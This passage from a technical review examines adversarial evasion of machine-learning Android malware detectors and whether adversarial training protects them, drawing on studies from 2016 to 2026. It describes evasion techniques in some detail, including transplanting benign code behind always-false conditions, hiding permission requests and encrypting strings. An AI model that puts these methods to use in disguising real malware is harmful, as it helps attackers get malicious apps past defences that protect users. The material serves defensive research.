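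|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 88.8–97.1% | 94.0% | 31.4 on average | about 63% |
| Neural network | 91.3–97.5% | 95.1% | 32.9 on average | about 62% |
| Boosted decision trees | 86.2–96.7% | 92.9% | 40.3 to 48.0 | 45–53% |

The last column is calculated with the falls as percentage points. If they are relative reductions, slightly more malware gets through than the column shows, about 64% for the first two detectors.

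Adding 200 samples to some 32,000 training apps takes little extra work, and a fall of over 30 points is much larger than the six points that Grosse and colleagues reported for a single small batch. But the two language models generate samples without using the detector, so the attack did not adapt to the retraining, and the retrained detectors were tested on the kind of samples they had trained on. Even so, most of the samples still evaded the linear detector and the neural network. Lan and Nait-Abdesselam did not test the retrained detectors against any other attack or report their false positive rates.

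### The 2025 robust detection competition

A competition at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning came closer to a test with an unfamiliar attack. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà describe its rules and their winning entry in *DeepTrust* (2025). Entrants trained detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The organisers tested them on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, and excluded any detector that flagged more than 1% of the benign ones.

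In the first track, a genetic algorithm altered the DREBIN features of the malware. It started from sets of changes based on features of benign apps, then repeatedly combined and mutated the sets that gave the lowest malware scores. It could add features and remove certain types of feature, with a limit of 25, 50 or 100 changes. It had access to the detector's scores but not its weights.

DeepTrust consists of two neural networks with adversarial training of different strengths. During training, the procedure changed the features with the largest loss gradients, up to 75 per app for the weaker network and 100 for the stronger one. The stronger network also learned from partly softened labels. To classify an app, DeepTrust goes through these steps:

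1. If the stronger network gives a malware score of at least 0.78, flag the app.
2. Otherwise, flag it if the weaker network's score is at least 0.5.
3. If neither network has flagged the app, use an anomaly detector trained on benign apps to choose whose verdict counts. Either the weaker network's benign verdict stands, or the stronger network decides with a threshold of 0.5.

Malware therefore has to get past both networks. The table shows the percentage of malware detected by DeepTrust and by several detectors the paper compares with it.

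| Detector | Benign apps flagged | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 |
| DeepTrust's stronger network alone | 1.70% | 80.2 | 47.0 | 26.6 | 12.4 |
| DeepTrust's weaker network alone | 0.44% | 75.5 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| Linear detector with evenly spread weights | 0.44% | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 |
| Original DREBIN detector | 0.36% | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
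| Ordinary neural network | 0.38% | 75.4 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| Same network, trained on up to 75 changes | 1.06% | 81.4 | 31.4 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| Same network, trained on up to 100 changes | 1.56% | 84.2 | 37.7 | 17.6 | 9.6 |

The last three rows isolate the effect of adversarial training. Training on gradient-based samples at least doubled the share of malware detected after the genetic algorithm made 25 changes. However, the attack was not entirely new for the winning entry, because Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues had chosen its training settings by testing candidate networks against feature-space attacks on validation data.

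The adversarially trained networks also raised about three to four times as many false alarms as the ordinary network and caught more unaltered malware. An ordinary network with a lower threshold would also do both. DeepTrust's weaker network is a better match for the ordinary one because it flags almost the same share of benign apps. It detected 17.0% of the malware after 25 changes, compared with 15.3% for the ordinary network, but did slightly worse after 50 and 100. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in size and other settings, but it suggests that part of the apparent gain came from flagging more apps overall.

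DeepTrust as a whole did better than the other detectors within the 1% limit. With 100 changes, it detected 3.7 times as much malware as the runner-up, the linear detector with evenly spread weights. The misclassification rate, the share of normally detected malware that the attack got past DeepTrust, was about 45% with 25 changes and 75% with 100.

Some of this resistance may arise because the score the attacker sees can jump when the decision passes from one network to the other, which makes it hard to tell which changes help. This unpredictability may only make evasions harder to find, much as gradient masking does, though Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues consider it a strength. An attacker who knew both networks could lower their scores together, but the competition included no such attack.

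In the second track, attacks altered actual apps, again with up to 100 changes. DeepTrust was not an official entrant, but in the researchers' own evaluation it detected 77.7% of the attacked malware, almost as much as without an attack. A third track measured how well detectors performed on newer apps, and DeepTrust came second to the original DREBIN detector.

### New searches and new additions

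McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, separately tested attackers who search in a new way and attackers who have new things to add. They trained seven types of detector, including DeepDrebin, on about 10,000 DREBIN features. Their attacks add code fragments from benign apps, and the researchers calculated in advance which features each fragment would switch on.

McFadden and colleagues used two attacks. The greedy attack always picks the fragment that contributes most to lowering the malware score. REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning to learn by trial and error which fragment to add next. The researchers adversarially trained each detector for 15 rounds with one attack, then tested it with both. In these tests, the attackers had full access to the hardened detector. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

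| Detector | Attack used in training | Greedy attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven | Greedy | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| Average of seven | Learned | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| DeepDrebin | Greedy | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| DeepDrebin | Learned | 17.2% | 7.2% |

On average, training on the greedy attack gave much less protection against the learned attack. McFadden and colleagues say this is because the greedy attack follows the same few paths each time, while the learned attack tries many different combinations as it trains, and all the successful ones become training samples.

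DeepDrebin provides the best evidence that adversarial training can protect this kind of network against a search not used in training. It did much better than the average, and training against either attack also protected it against the other. Without adversarial training, even attackers who could see only its verdicts evaded it about 95% of the time, averaged over three sets of features. Its F1 score on unaltered apps, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, rose slightly in the first month of testing, from 79.4 without the training to 80.1 or 81.3 with it.

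The protection mostly disappeared when the attacker had new fragments. McFadden and colleagues repeated the training with half of the fragments, then gradually made the other half available to the attacker. The learned attack's average success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3% against detectors trained on that attack, and from 49.5% to 96.1% against detectors trained on the greedy attack. McFadden and colleagues do not give separate figures for DeepDrebin in this test. The fragments all come from benign apps, so an attacker can look in any app store for ones the defender has not trained on.

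## Tests that modify working apps

Most of the attacks described so far changed an app's feature vector, not the app itself. Park (2020) notes in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* that many proposed attacks likewise produce a vector instead of a runnable program. A real attacker needs the program, and a detector that resists altered vectors may still miss altered apps.

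### The argument that manifest edits are harmless

Grosse and colleagues worked from the feature lists that come with the DREBIN collection. Their procedure does not include rebuilding an app with its new manifest, installing it, or checking that it still does what its author intended. They argue that the malware keeps working because an extra line in the manifest does not interfere with the rest of the app. Their pseudocode restricts the attack to a set *I* of features that are safe to add. In the experiments, this set contained every manifest feature, and they describe no checks on individual features.

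The argument is strong for permissions. An app that requests permission to change the sound settings and never uses it should run as before. The argument is weaker for components and intents. If a manifest declares a receiver whose code doesn't exist, the app can still be installed but will crash if the system tries to start the receiver. Intent categories such as DEFAULT, one of the attack's most common additions, have to go inside an intent filter, which specifies the requests that a component can handle. A badly placed filter could make the phone offer the malware as a way to open PDF files, for example. An attacker could avoid this by using a filter that the app already has, but the vector doesn't specify where the category should go.

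In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) accept that the manifest additions preserve the malware's function, but object that a defender can easily find and remove them by looking for permissions that the code never uses or classes that don't exist. None of the defences from 2016 included such a check.

### Feature space and problem space

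The feature space is the set of all possible vectors, and the problem space is the set of actual apps. DREBIN's extractor, φ, turns an app *z* into its vector *x* = φ(*z*). No general method exists for turning an altered vector into a working app. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

Some feature vectors match no possible app. DREBIN marks a permission as used if the code contains a call that needs it, so no app's vector can have this mark without such a call. Other vectors match only apps that no longer do what the attacker needs. For example, an attacker can set the feature for sending text messages to 0 in the vector, but malware that makes money from premium texts still has to send them.

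Inserting code also tends to switch on several features at once. A new function call needs valid inputs, and the code that prepares them may contain other calls, addresses or component names. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extras side-effect features. If an attacker wants the change δ and applies a series of edits *T* to the app, the result is

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where η stands for the side effects. They can help or hurt the attacker. In the worked example of the 2016 attack, adding feature *a* left the small network's malware score at 0.4, and adding *c* then lowered it to −0.5. Suppose the only available code with *c* also contains a feature that raises the score by 0.6. The score then falls only to 0.1, and the attacker has to add *d* as well to bring it to −0.4.

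Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an evasive app can exist only if an evasive vector exists within the limits set for the feature space. The converse holds only if the attacker can also produce every permitted vector exactly. The proof also assumes that the limits allow every change that real edits could make. A limit of 20 manifest features is too narrow for this, because an attacker can also insert code. A network that withstood every possible set of 20 manifest additions could therefore still miss a modified app.

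### Transplanting benign code into malware

Pierazzi and colleagues listed four constraints that an attack on real programs should satisfy and built an Android attack to meet them. The table compares their attack with the manifest attack.

| Constraint | Code transplants | Manifest additions |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations: the edits an attacker can automate | adding code from benign apps | adding up to 20 manifest entries |
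| Preserved semantics: the program still does its job | the new code never runs | entries should not affect existing code |
| Plausibility: the program looks genuine to an analyst | whole pieces of real code, few new permissions | a feature count near the normal range |
| Robustness to preprocessing: simple clean-up does not undo the edits | a program analyser cannot easily tell that the code never runs | a check for unused permissions or missing classes can undo them |

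The transplant attack assumes white-box access and has five steps:

1. Pick the 500 features that count most towards "benign".
2. For each feature, find benign apps that have it and cut out the relevant code, along with the functions it calls and the statements that prepare its inputs. Collect five such pieces per feature.
3. Insert each piece into a nearly empty app to see which features it switches on. Discard pieces that raise the malware score overall.
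4. For a given malicious app, rank the pieces by how much their new features would lower its score. Go down the list until the detector would class the app as benign, skipping any piece that adds more than one permission or a permission that Android lists as dangerous.
5. Insert the chosen pieces into the app and run the detector on the result.

The attack places each piece of new code behind a condition that is always false. The condition depends on a random logic formula, typically with 40 variables and 184 clauses, that almost certainly has no solution, though this is hard for an analyser to prove. The attack leaves out intent filters because they could change how the phone treats the app even if the new code never runs.

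Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and trained two linear detectors on a random 66% of them. One was the original DREBIN detector. The other was Sec-SVM, a hardened version by Demontis and colleagues that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. The attack evaded both detectors every time its tool succeeded in inserting code into an app. The insertion usually took less than 100 seconds.

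The tool, a research program called FlowDroid, often failed. When attacks aimed only to cross the decision boundary, it completed 89.5% of the transplants against the original detector and 80.4% against Sec-SVM. When attacks aimed further into the benign region, it completed 85% and 73.3%. Pierazzi and colleagues exclude these failures from the success rate because software bugs caused them, not the detectors.

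Counting the failures as unsuccessful attacks gives a more cautious estimate. Without an attack, the original detector missed 10% of the 5,952 malicious test apps (it caught 5,330), and Sec-SVM missed 31% (it caught 4,108). On this count, attacks that just crossed the boundary would have raised the share missed to about 91% for the original detector and 86% for Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM's small advantage under attack depends entirely on the bugs.

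Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, as its designers intended. But one piece of code can supply many features, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of how much work the attacker has to do. The limit of 20 additions in the 2016 experiments has the same weakness.

Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started the modified apps in an emulator, which showed that the edits had not broken the apps' basic structure. The test did not confirm that every malicious function still worked. As in 2016, the claim that the functions survived rests partly on argument, but adding code that never runs supports it better than adding an untested manifest entry. They attacked only linear detectors, so the 100% rate does not carry over directly to a neural network.

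### Retraining on vectors and testing on real Android apps

Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, tested whether retraining a detector on altered feature vectors protects it against altered apps. They used about 5,700 malicious apps from the DREBIN collection and 75,000 benign ones from Google Play. Their detectors included a linear support vector machine and a neural network, both using DREBIN features. The neural network had two hidden layers of 160 units each, close to the 200 per layer in the 2016 network.

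The researchers retrained each detector over several rounds, starting from 40 malicious apps. In each round, they attacked the apps, added the resulting vectors to the training data and trained again. Two of the attacks changed only the feature vectors, without checking whether a working app could have the new vector. Coordinate greedy is a local search that changes one feature at a time to lower the malware score, with a penalty for large changes. Salt and pepper noise sets random features to 0 or 1 until the detector gives the wrong answer.

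The other four attacks edit the apps themselves. One encrypts fixed strings in the code. Another encodes suspicious calls, strings and addresses, and decodes them when the app runs. Two more hide permission requests from the detector by rewriting them with a different manifest tag. One rewrites all the requests and the other a random selection. None of the attacks uses the detector's weights or scores. The table gives the percentage of 100 modified malicious apps that each detector caught.

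| Detector | Attack on the apps | No retraining | Retrained on coordinate greedy | Retrained on noise | Retrained on the same app attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Hidden code features | 65 | 80 | 69 | 90 |
| Linear | Encrypted strings | 80 | 78 | 85 | 92 |
| Linear | All permissions hidden | 42 | 53 | 55 | 88 |
| Linear | Some permissions hidden | 47 | 59 | 53 | 84 |
| Neural network | Hidden code features | 77 | 74 | 78 | 80 |
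| Neural network | Encrypted strings | 84 | 84 | 83 | 84 |
| Neural network | All permissions hidden | 61 | 50 | 62 | 88 |
| Neural network | Some permissions hidden | 59 | 51 | 63 | 81 |

Retraining the linear detector on vectors helped in seven of eight comparisons, by 4 to 15 points, while retraining it on the modified apps helped by 12 to 46 points. The neural network gained at most 4 points from retraining on vectors, and retraining with coordinate greedy made it worse against both permission attacks. Retraining the network on apps with hidden permissions raised its detection of such apps by more than 20 points, so it could learn a defence from suitable samples.

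With 100 test apps, the smaller differences mean little. Even the largest fall, from 61% to 50%, is within the 95% margin of error for two independent samples, which is about 14 points, although the true margin is probably narrower because the same apps were tested twice. Berger and colleagues also report a second set of results, in which retraining on apps with all permissions hidden raised the network's detection rate from 58% to 77% instead of from 61% to 88%. The two rates after retraining differ by 11 points, as much as the largest fall in the table. It is therefore safer to conclude that training on vectors did not noticeably protect the network than that it did harm.

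All the retrained detectors had an area under the ROC curve of about 99% or more on unaltered apps. This figure measures how well a detector ranks malware above benign apps across all thresholds. It would stay the same if retraining raised every app's malware score by the same amount, so it doesn't rule out extra false alarms at the threshold in use.

The type of feature an attack changes may explain much of the pattern. Encrypting a string often changes nothing that DREBIN extracts, which leaves little for retraining to fix. Hiding permissions removes features that carry a lot of weight in both detectors. The two vector attacks could also remove features, so the difference between adding and removing features cannot fully explain why training on them failed. However, these attacks could select from all the features, and nothing in particular steered them toward removing permissions as a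 group.

Training on real apps did not guarantee protection either. In the second set of results, the network's detection of apps with all permissions hidden fell by 7 points after retraining on encrypted strings or hidden code features. Retraining on hidden permissions improved detection against all four attacks.

Berger and colleagues found a much starker contrast with MaMaDroid, a detector based on the probabilities of calls between parts of an app's code. They attacked it by moving code files within the app and updating every reference to them. A random forest using these features caught none of the modified apps before or after retraining on vectors. Retraining on the modified apps raised detection to 77% for one version of the attack and 96% for the other. Moving a file shifts many probabilities together, whereas the vector attacks changed them individually.

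### A test on Windows malware

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on Windows programs. Their detector was a random forest with 24,222 features, many of them for imported functions. The realistic attack, AIMED, makes ten changes to a malicious file and uses a genetic algorithm to improve its variants. It runs each variant in an isolated environment to check that the file still works.

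They retrained the detector on samples made from 1,500 malicious files. Gradient steps produced one set of samples, and a genetic search on feature vectors produced two more, one with and one without rules about which features can change and how they depend on each other. One such rule is that the number of individual imports marked in a vector cannot exceed the recorded total. They tested each detector on the malware it caught before the attack, which was 1,069 files for the detector without retraining.

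| Training samples | Share that obeyed the rules | Detection after AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.25% |
| Gradient steps on vectors | 0% | 76.83% |
| Genetic search without rules | 2% | 75.35% |
| Genetic search with rules | 100% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 95.24% |

None of the vector attacks made a measurable difference. The changes were all below 1 point, and with about 1,000 files, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two detectors is around 3.6 points. Using 6,000 vector samples instead of 1,500 did not help, whereas training on AIMED samples cut their misclassification rate from 23.75% to 4.76%. Vector samples that obeyed the known rules did no better than samples that broke them, so plausible vectors are not enough if they differ from those of the real attack.

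Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction and size of the changes. The directions in which AIMED and each vector attack moved a sample had an average cosine similarity of 0.39, equivalent to an angle of about 67 degrees. To compare size, they divided the distance an attack moved a malicious file by the distance to the nearest file that the detector correctly classed as benign. This ratio averaged 42.26 for AIMED and about 0.02 for the vector attacks.

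The gap in size probably varies more between files than these averages suggest. The reported standard deviation is zero for AIMED and 629.34 for the genetic search with rules, whose average is only 0.02. These two standard deviations look swapped. If they are, a few files that started very close to a benign one could account for most of AIMED's high average.

A random forest also has no gradients to follow, so Dyrmishi and colleagues computed the gradient steps on a separate neural network. The resulting samples may not have exposed the random forest's own weaknesses. But the genetic searches, which do not depend on gradients, failed too.

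### Where training on vectors did help

In one case from the same study, unrealistic samples worked as well as realistic ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained neural networks to detect botnets, groups of infected computers under an attacker's control, from their network traffic. Training on samples altered by gradient steps, none of which followed the rules for real traffic, raised detection under a realistic attack from 0%, 70.84% and 84.85% to 100% on all three datasets. In one dataset they examined closely, the gradient and realistic attacks both made their largest changes to the number of bytes sent from port 443. The cosine similarity between the two attacks ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 across the datasets.

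Similar directions did not always produce the same benefit. In a test on film reviews, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a language model on misspelled words and tested it against an attack that replaces words with synonyms. The directions had a similarity of 0.89, but accuracy under attack rose only from 5.49% to 9.34%, compared with 17.72% after training on synonyms. The misspelled samples formed tighter clusters and covered less of the area that the synonym attack reached. Direction and size therefore help explain the results, but they are not enough to predict how much protection training will give.

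Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, studied these conditions for Android by varying the data, features, detector type and training settings together and testing the results with realistic attacks. They found that training on samples that correspond to working apps helps a detector keep its accuracy on unaltered apps, but makes it harder to evade only under some conditions. In their tests, adversarial training was more effective with a small, dense set of features than with a large, sparse one, if the model and the attack were well matched. The proportion of attacked samples in the training data determined the balance between robustness and accuracy on unaltered apps. Contrary to some earlier work, they found that adding more attacked samples could bring a real benefit.

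The 2016 network was a difficult case by these criteria because it had so many sparse features and trained on so few attacked samples. Bostani and colleagues found that in feature spaces like DREBIN's, robustness depends mainly on whether training and the real attack involve the same features, and less on how smooth the decision boundary is. This agrees with the botnet result and with the gains Berger and colleagues got from retraining on hidden permissions.

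Bostani and colleagues warn against judging a defence only by how well the trained detector performs, without considering how robust it was before the defence was applied. For example, on apps with all permissions hidden, retraining on noise raised the neural network's detection rate from 61% to 62% and the linear detector's from 42% to 55%. The network still caught more of these apps after retraining, but retraining improved the linear detector more.

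### Networks hardened only against manifest additions

The 2016 training samples still have some use despite these results. If an attacker edits the manifest and adds the same common permissions and intents, the changes will be much like those the network was trained on. The samples are also more realistic than random noise, since most of the edits are probably possible. However, the 2016 retraining results give little reason to expect a network to learn much from them.

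Other real attacks make changes that those samples don't contain. Transplanted code can add API calls, network addresses and whole components, all typical of benign apps. Retraining a network to give less weight to a few dozen manifest features doesn't directly address these additions. Hiding permissions removes evidence of malice instead of adding signs of a benign app, so a network could ignore every added feature and still miss the malware. A low misclassification rate against manifest additions is therefore weak evidence that a network can resist either attack.

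It is hard to say how weak, because none of these studies repeats the 2016 defence. Berger and colleagues used the same malware and a similar network, but their vector attacks could add or remove any feature. Pierazzi and colleagues only added features, but they attacked linear detectors that had not been adversarially trained. Dyrmishi and colleagues studied a different operating system and a different kind of model.

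A direct test would retrain the 2016 network on manifest additions, then attack it both by editing manifests and by transplanting code. Researchers would run the modified apps to check that the malware still works, and would try the same attacks on an undefended network with the same false positive rate for comparison. If retraining helped against the edited manifests but not the transplants, the network would have learned which features the first attack uses. If it helped against both, that would be some evidence of broader robustness.

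## Monthly retraining on attacked apps from 2021 to 2024

In a November 2026 study, Herzog and colleagues retrained DeepDrebin every month for three years on recent apps, while an attacker altered the malware. They wanted a baseline for their own detectors, but their results are also the closest modern test of the 2016 defence.

### The data and the monthly updates

The apps come from Hypercube, a collection introduced in *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025). The version used here holds 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, each dated by its upload date. About 10% are malicious, meaning at least two VirusTotal scanners flagged them. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on the apps from 2021, chose its settings on the first half of 2022, and reported results for the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

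Each month, a detector scored the new apps and received the true labels of the 400 it was least sure about. This procedure, called active learning, simulates an analyst who has time to check only some of the apps. An average of about 4,700 new apps appeared each month, so the analyst would check roughly one in twelve.

DeepDrebin kept its two layers of 200 units but used only 10,000 features, the strings with the largest weights in a linear detector. Training ran for 40 epochs. The 10 epochs used in 2016, at a lower learning rate, gave a result 6 points worse on the apps from early 2022.

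The main measure of detection is the F1 score, which combines detected malware (TP), false alarms (FP) and missed malware (FN):

$$F_1=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN}}$$

The error rates published in 2016 for a malware ratio of 0.3 correspond to an F1 of about 82%. DeepDrebin scored 37.5% on the new apps with no attacker. Hypercube was hard for every detector in the study, and the best reached only 48.1%.

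### Five attackers against the same network

All five attackers insert up to 100 code fragments from benign apps into each malicious app. Herzog and colleagues calculated in advance which features each fragment adds, so they could run the attacks on feature vectors without building every app. In the first round of tests, they left the altered apps out of the monthly retraining. The table shows DeepDrebin's results.

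| Attacker | Can see | Choice of fragments | Evasion rate | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind random | verdicts | any of 33,280, at random | 49.5% | 22.1% |
| Informed random | verdicts and feature set | random, from 3,143 that change the vector in distinct ways | 76.8% | 11.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | also the malware score | search guided by the score, with some permission and intent edits | 30.2% | 28.9% |
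| EvadeDroid | also the malware score | random, but keeps a fragment only if the score falls | 99.4% | 0.4% |
| APG | the whole model | always the fragment that lowers the score most | 100% | 0.0% |

Monthly retraining on unaltered apps therefore gave no protection against the white-box attack, APG. The evasion rate also depends heavily on the attacker's search method. AdvDroidZero has access to the malware score but did worse than an attack that inserts code blindly. Someone who tested DeepDrebin only with AdvDroidZero would conclude that it withstands 70% of attacks, although a better search gets every detected app past it.

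### Letting attacked apps into the retraining

In the next tests, APG altered all the malware from January 2022 onwards, and the altered apps replaced the originals in the monthly pool. Any altered apps among the 400 the model was least certain about were labeled as malware and added to the training data.

Herzog and colleagues tested two attackers. The first stops as soon as the network classes the app as benign. Its apps tend to lie close to the decision boundary, where the network's confidence is low, so the analyst is likely to check and label them. Monthly retraining on these apps then becomes a form of adversarial training. The second attacker keeps inserting code until the network classes the app as benign with enough confidence that the app should escape labelling.

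Evasion fell from 100% to 55.4% with the first attacker and 49.5% with the second. DeepDrebin's F1 scores were 17.4% and 17.7%, less than half its score without an attack.

The more cautious attacker had a lower evasion rate, which seems odd. One possible reason is that its apps contain more inserted code, so the network learned about more fragments from those that still reached the analyst. The two F1 scores are nearly the same, though, so the difference in evasion rate mattered little to the operator.

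### Why the lower evasion rate overstates the gain

The evasion rate of 55.4%, like the misclassification rate of 2016, counts only malware that the network detected before the attacker altered it. The network still catches nearly 45% of that malware after the attack. Herzog and colleagues use the F1 score to account for the malware that the network missed even before it was altered.

The two figures together give a rough estimate of the share of all malware that the network caught. If *p* is the precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malicious, the share of malware caught is

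$$r=\frac{F_1\,p}{2p-F_1}$$

If the network's precision was perfect, an F1 of 17.4% means that it caught 9.5% of the attacked malware. If its precision was 25%, it caught 13%. The network still detected 44.6% of the malware it had detected before the attack, so it must have recognised only about 21% to 30% of the malware in its original form. This estimate is approximate because the published F1 may be an average of monthly scores, while the evasion rate pools all the months.

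Retraining on attacked apps helped, but the network still missed about 90% of the malware. Without those apps in the training data, APG reduced the F1 score to zero. The improvement is much smaller than one would expect from a drop in evasion from 100% to 55.4%.

### Detectors that gained more or nothing at all

The same retraining had very different effects on other detectors. The table compares six of them under APG. All six had an evasion rate of 100% when retrained without the altered apps.

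| Detector | F1 without attack | Evasion, first attacker | F1 | Evasion, second attacker | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Sec-SVM (linear, evenly spread weights) | 26.9% | 85.8% | 5.5% | 90.0% | 3.4% |
| Random forest | 38.3% | 79.6% | 7.5% | 72.7% | 7.1% |
| TIF (network trained for stability over time) | 39.6% | 96.7% | 1.9% | 99.4% | 0.4% |
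| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 55.4% | 17.4% | 49.5% | 17.7% |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 43.6% | 26.0% | 32.3% | 20.7% | 34.1% |

DRMD gained the most of the six. It is a neural network that learns from rewards for its verdicts, and *DRMD* (2025) reports that it also beat DREBIN and DeepDrebin on newer apps when there was no attacker. Under attack, it kept about three quarters of its F1 score. But its confidence became less useful for predicting its errors, at least with the first attacker, which matters to an operator who uses that confidence to decide which apps an analyst should check.

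Monthly retraining did not help the linear DREBIN detector. Retraining can shrink the weights of the features that last month's attacks added, but evasion stays easy as long as attackers can add enough other fragments that lower the score. Capping the weights, as Sec-SVM does, helped only a little.

Part of DRMD's advantage may come from the apps it trains on. Each update uses only the newest 5,000 labels, about a year's worth at 400 a month, so from early 2023 onwards all its training data came from the period of the attack. DeepDrebin's updates appear to use the full set of labelled apps, in which a few hundred altered samples are outnumbered by tens of thousands of older ones. Results from two networks that Herzog and colleagues designed are consistent with this explanation. These networks trained each month on just the 400 new labels, and the first attacker's evasion rate against them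 fell from about 97% to 19.7% and 24.5%. But they also have a different architecture, so only a test of DeepDrebin with recent labels could show whether the choice of training data explains the difference.

McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors with adversarial training and then gave them ordinary monthly updates. The updates restored accuracy on new apps but made the detectors easier to evade again. Adding freshly attacked samples to every update preserved both accuracy and robustness. A single round of retraining, as in 2016, would therefore probably lose whatever effect it had once the operator started updating the network.

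### What differs from the 2016 experiment

The 55.4% and the 67% that Grosse and colleagues reported come from studies that share an architecture and a definition of the evasion rate but little else, so the lower figure does not show that retraining now works better.

| | Grosse and colleagues | Herzog and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | 2010–2012, several markets | 2021–2024, Google Play |
| Malware label | two of ten chosen scanners, no adware | any two scanners on VirusTotal |
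| Features | 545,333 | 10,000 |
| Attack | manifest features picked by gradient | code fragments picked by their effect on the score |
| Limit | 20 features | 100 fragments, often with several features each |
| Attacked samples in training | 20, 100 or 250, in one batch | those among the 400 least certain apps each month |
| Retraining | one extra epoch | monthly for three years |

The most important differences are the attack and its limit. In 2016, the attack got 63% to 69% of the detected malware past the undefended networks, so it was much weaker than APG even before any defence. The drops from 100% to 55.4% and from 73% to 67% therefore start from attacks of different strength.

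Labels can also change the evasion rate, even when nobody has weakened the detectors. McFadden and colleagues repeated their tests with a stricter rule that counted an app as malware only if at least four scanners flagged it. When their learned attack had access only to the detector's verdicts, its average success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. Under the stricter rule, detectors missed 46.9% of the malware from 2022 before the attack, down from 63.8%, and attackers could train better substitute models to practise on.

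### Random splits and the passage of time

Arp and colleagues split the apps at random, so their detector could learn from apps released after the ones it was tested on. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) place the evaluation by Grosse and colleagues in the same category.

They set out three rules for a realistic test. All training apps must be older than the test apps, benign and malicious apps must come from the same period, and the test set must contain a realistic share of malware, about 10% for Android. The DREBIN collection does not exaggerate the share of malware, but splitting it at random breaks the first rule.

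In *TESSERACT*, the extended version of that study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured how much the rule matters. They rebuilt both detectors and tested them on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, 10% of which were malicious.

| Detector | F1, random split | F1, trained on 2014 and tested on later years |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

In a time-ordered test, unlike a random split, whole malware families can be missing from the training data. Kan and colleagues also tracked DeepDrebin's monthly F1 without retraining. It averaged 0.69 in the first year, 0.55 in the second, and 0.35 and 0.37 in the last two. The 37.5% on Hypercube is therefore in line with other researchers' results for this network on later apps.

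The split can also distort measurements of robustness. A network is likely to be very confident about malware whose close relatives it has trained on, so an attacker must change that malware more to cross the decision boundary. Newer malware that the network barely detects should be easier to disguise. McFadden and colleagues limited some of their tests to a single year because drift raises the attacker's success rate.

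*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) measured the effect directly, but in network intrusion detectors. It compared a random split with a chronological one that used the earliest 70% of each attack family for training and the latest 30% for testing. With the chronological split, measured robustness fell from 0.909 to 0.803 for a convolutional neural network and from 0.998 to 0.985 for a random forest. Every family still appeared in training, so entirely new families could have a larger effect.

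If the same holds for Android, the misclassification rates reported in 2016 are too low for newer malware, both before and after retraining. The reported drop after retraining could be too large or too small. Pendlebury and colleagues argue that researchers must remove this bias before they can realistically judge defences against evasion.

The 2016 results describe one network's response to the DREBIN apps, and the age of those apps also limits the results. In Hypercube, 85% of the distinct strings from the test period never occur in the training year. The DREBIN apps are about ten years older than those in Hypercube, so the permissions, intents and component names that made malware look benign in 2012 may not do so now.

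### Copies and doubtful labels in DREBIN

*On Impact of Semantically Similar Apps in Android Malware Datasets* (2021) found that almost 50% of the 5,560 malicious apps in DREBIN are duplicates, with exactly the same sequences of instructions as other apps in the dataset. Duplicates can still differ in their images and in some strings, so their DREBIN vectors are not always identical.

A random split often puts copies of the same app in both the training set and the test set, which rewards a detector for remembering the app. Removing the duplicates multiplies the error rate by about 1.2 to 1.7, depending on the classifier, and changes the ranking of the classifiers.

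Copies also affect the retraining experiment. The second test probably included copies of apps from the training batch, even if Grosse and colleagues left out the apps themselves.

Duplication also increases the margin of error. If only half of the tested apps counted as independent, the margin for the difference between 73% and 67% would grow by about 40%, from 1.8–3.7 points to 2.6–5.2 points. The six-point drop would still exceed that margin, so duplication alone does not explain the drop.

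Some of DREBIN's benign labels may be wrong. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) reports that a recheck of benign DREBIN apps found 12,496 that at least one scanner flagged, mostly as adware or trojans. These were nearly a quarter of the benign apps in that study, and removing them left 42,333. The paper suggests that someone had poisoned the data. A simpler explanation is that Arp and colleagues labeled an app malicious only if at least two of ten scanners flagged it, whereas the recheck counted a flag from any one scanner. Still, if some of these apps are malicious, the 2016 networks learned to treat their features as benign, and the retraining batches may have reinforced the mistake.

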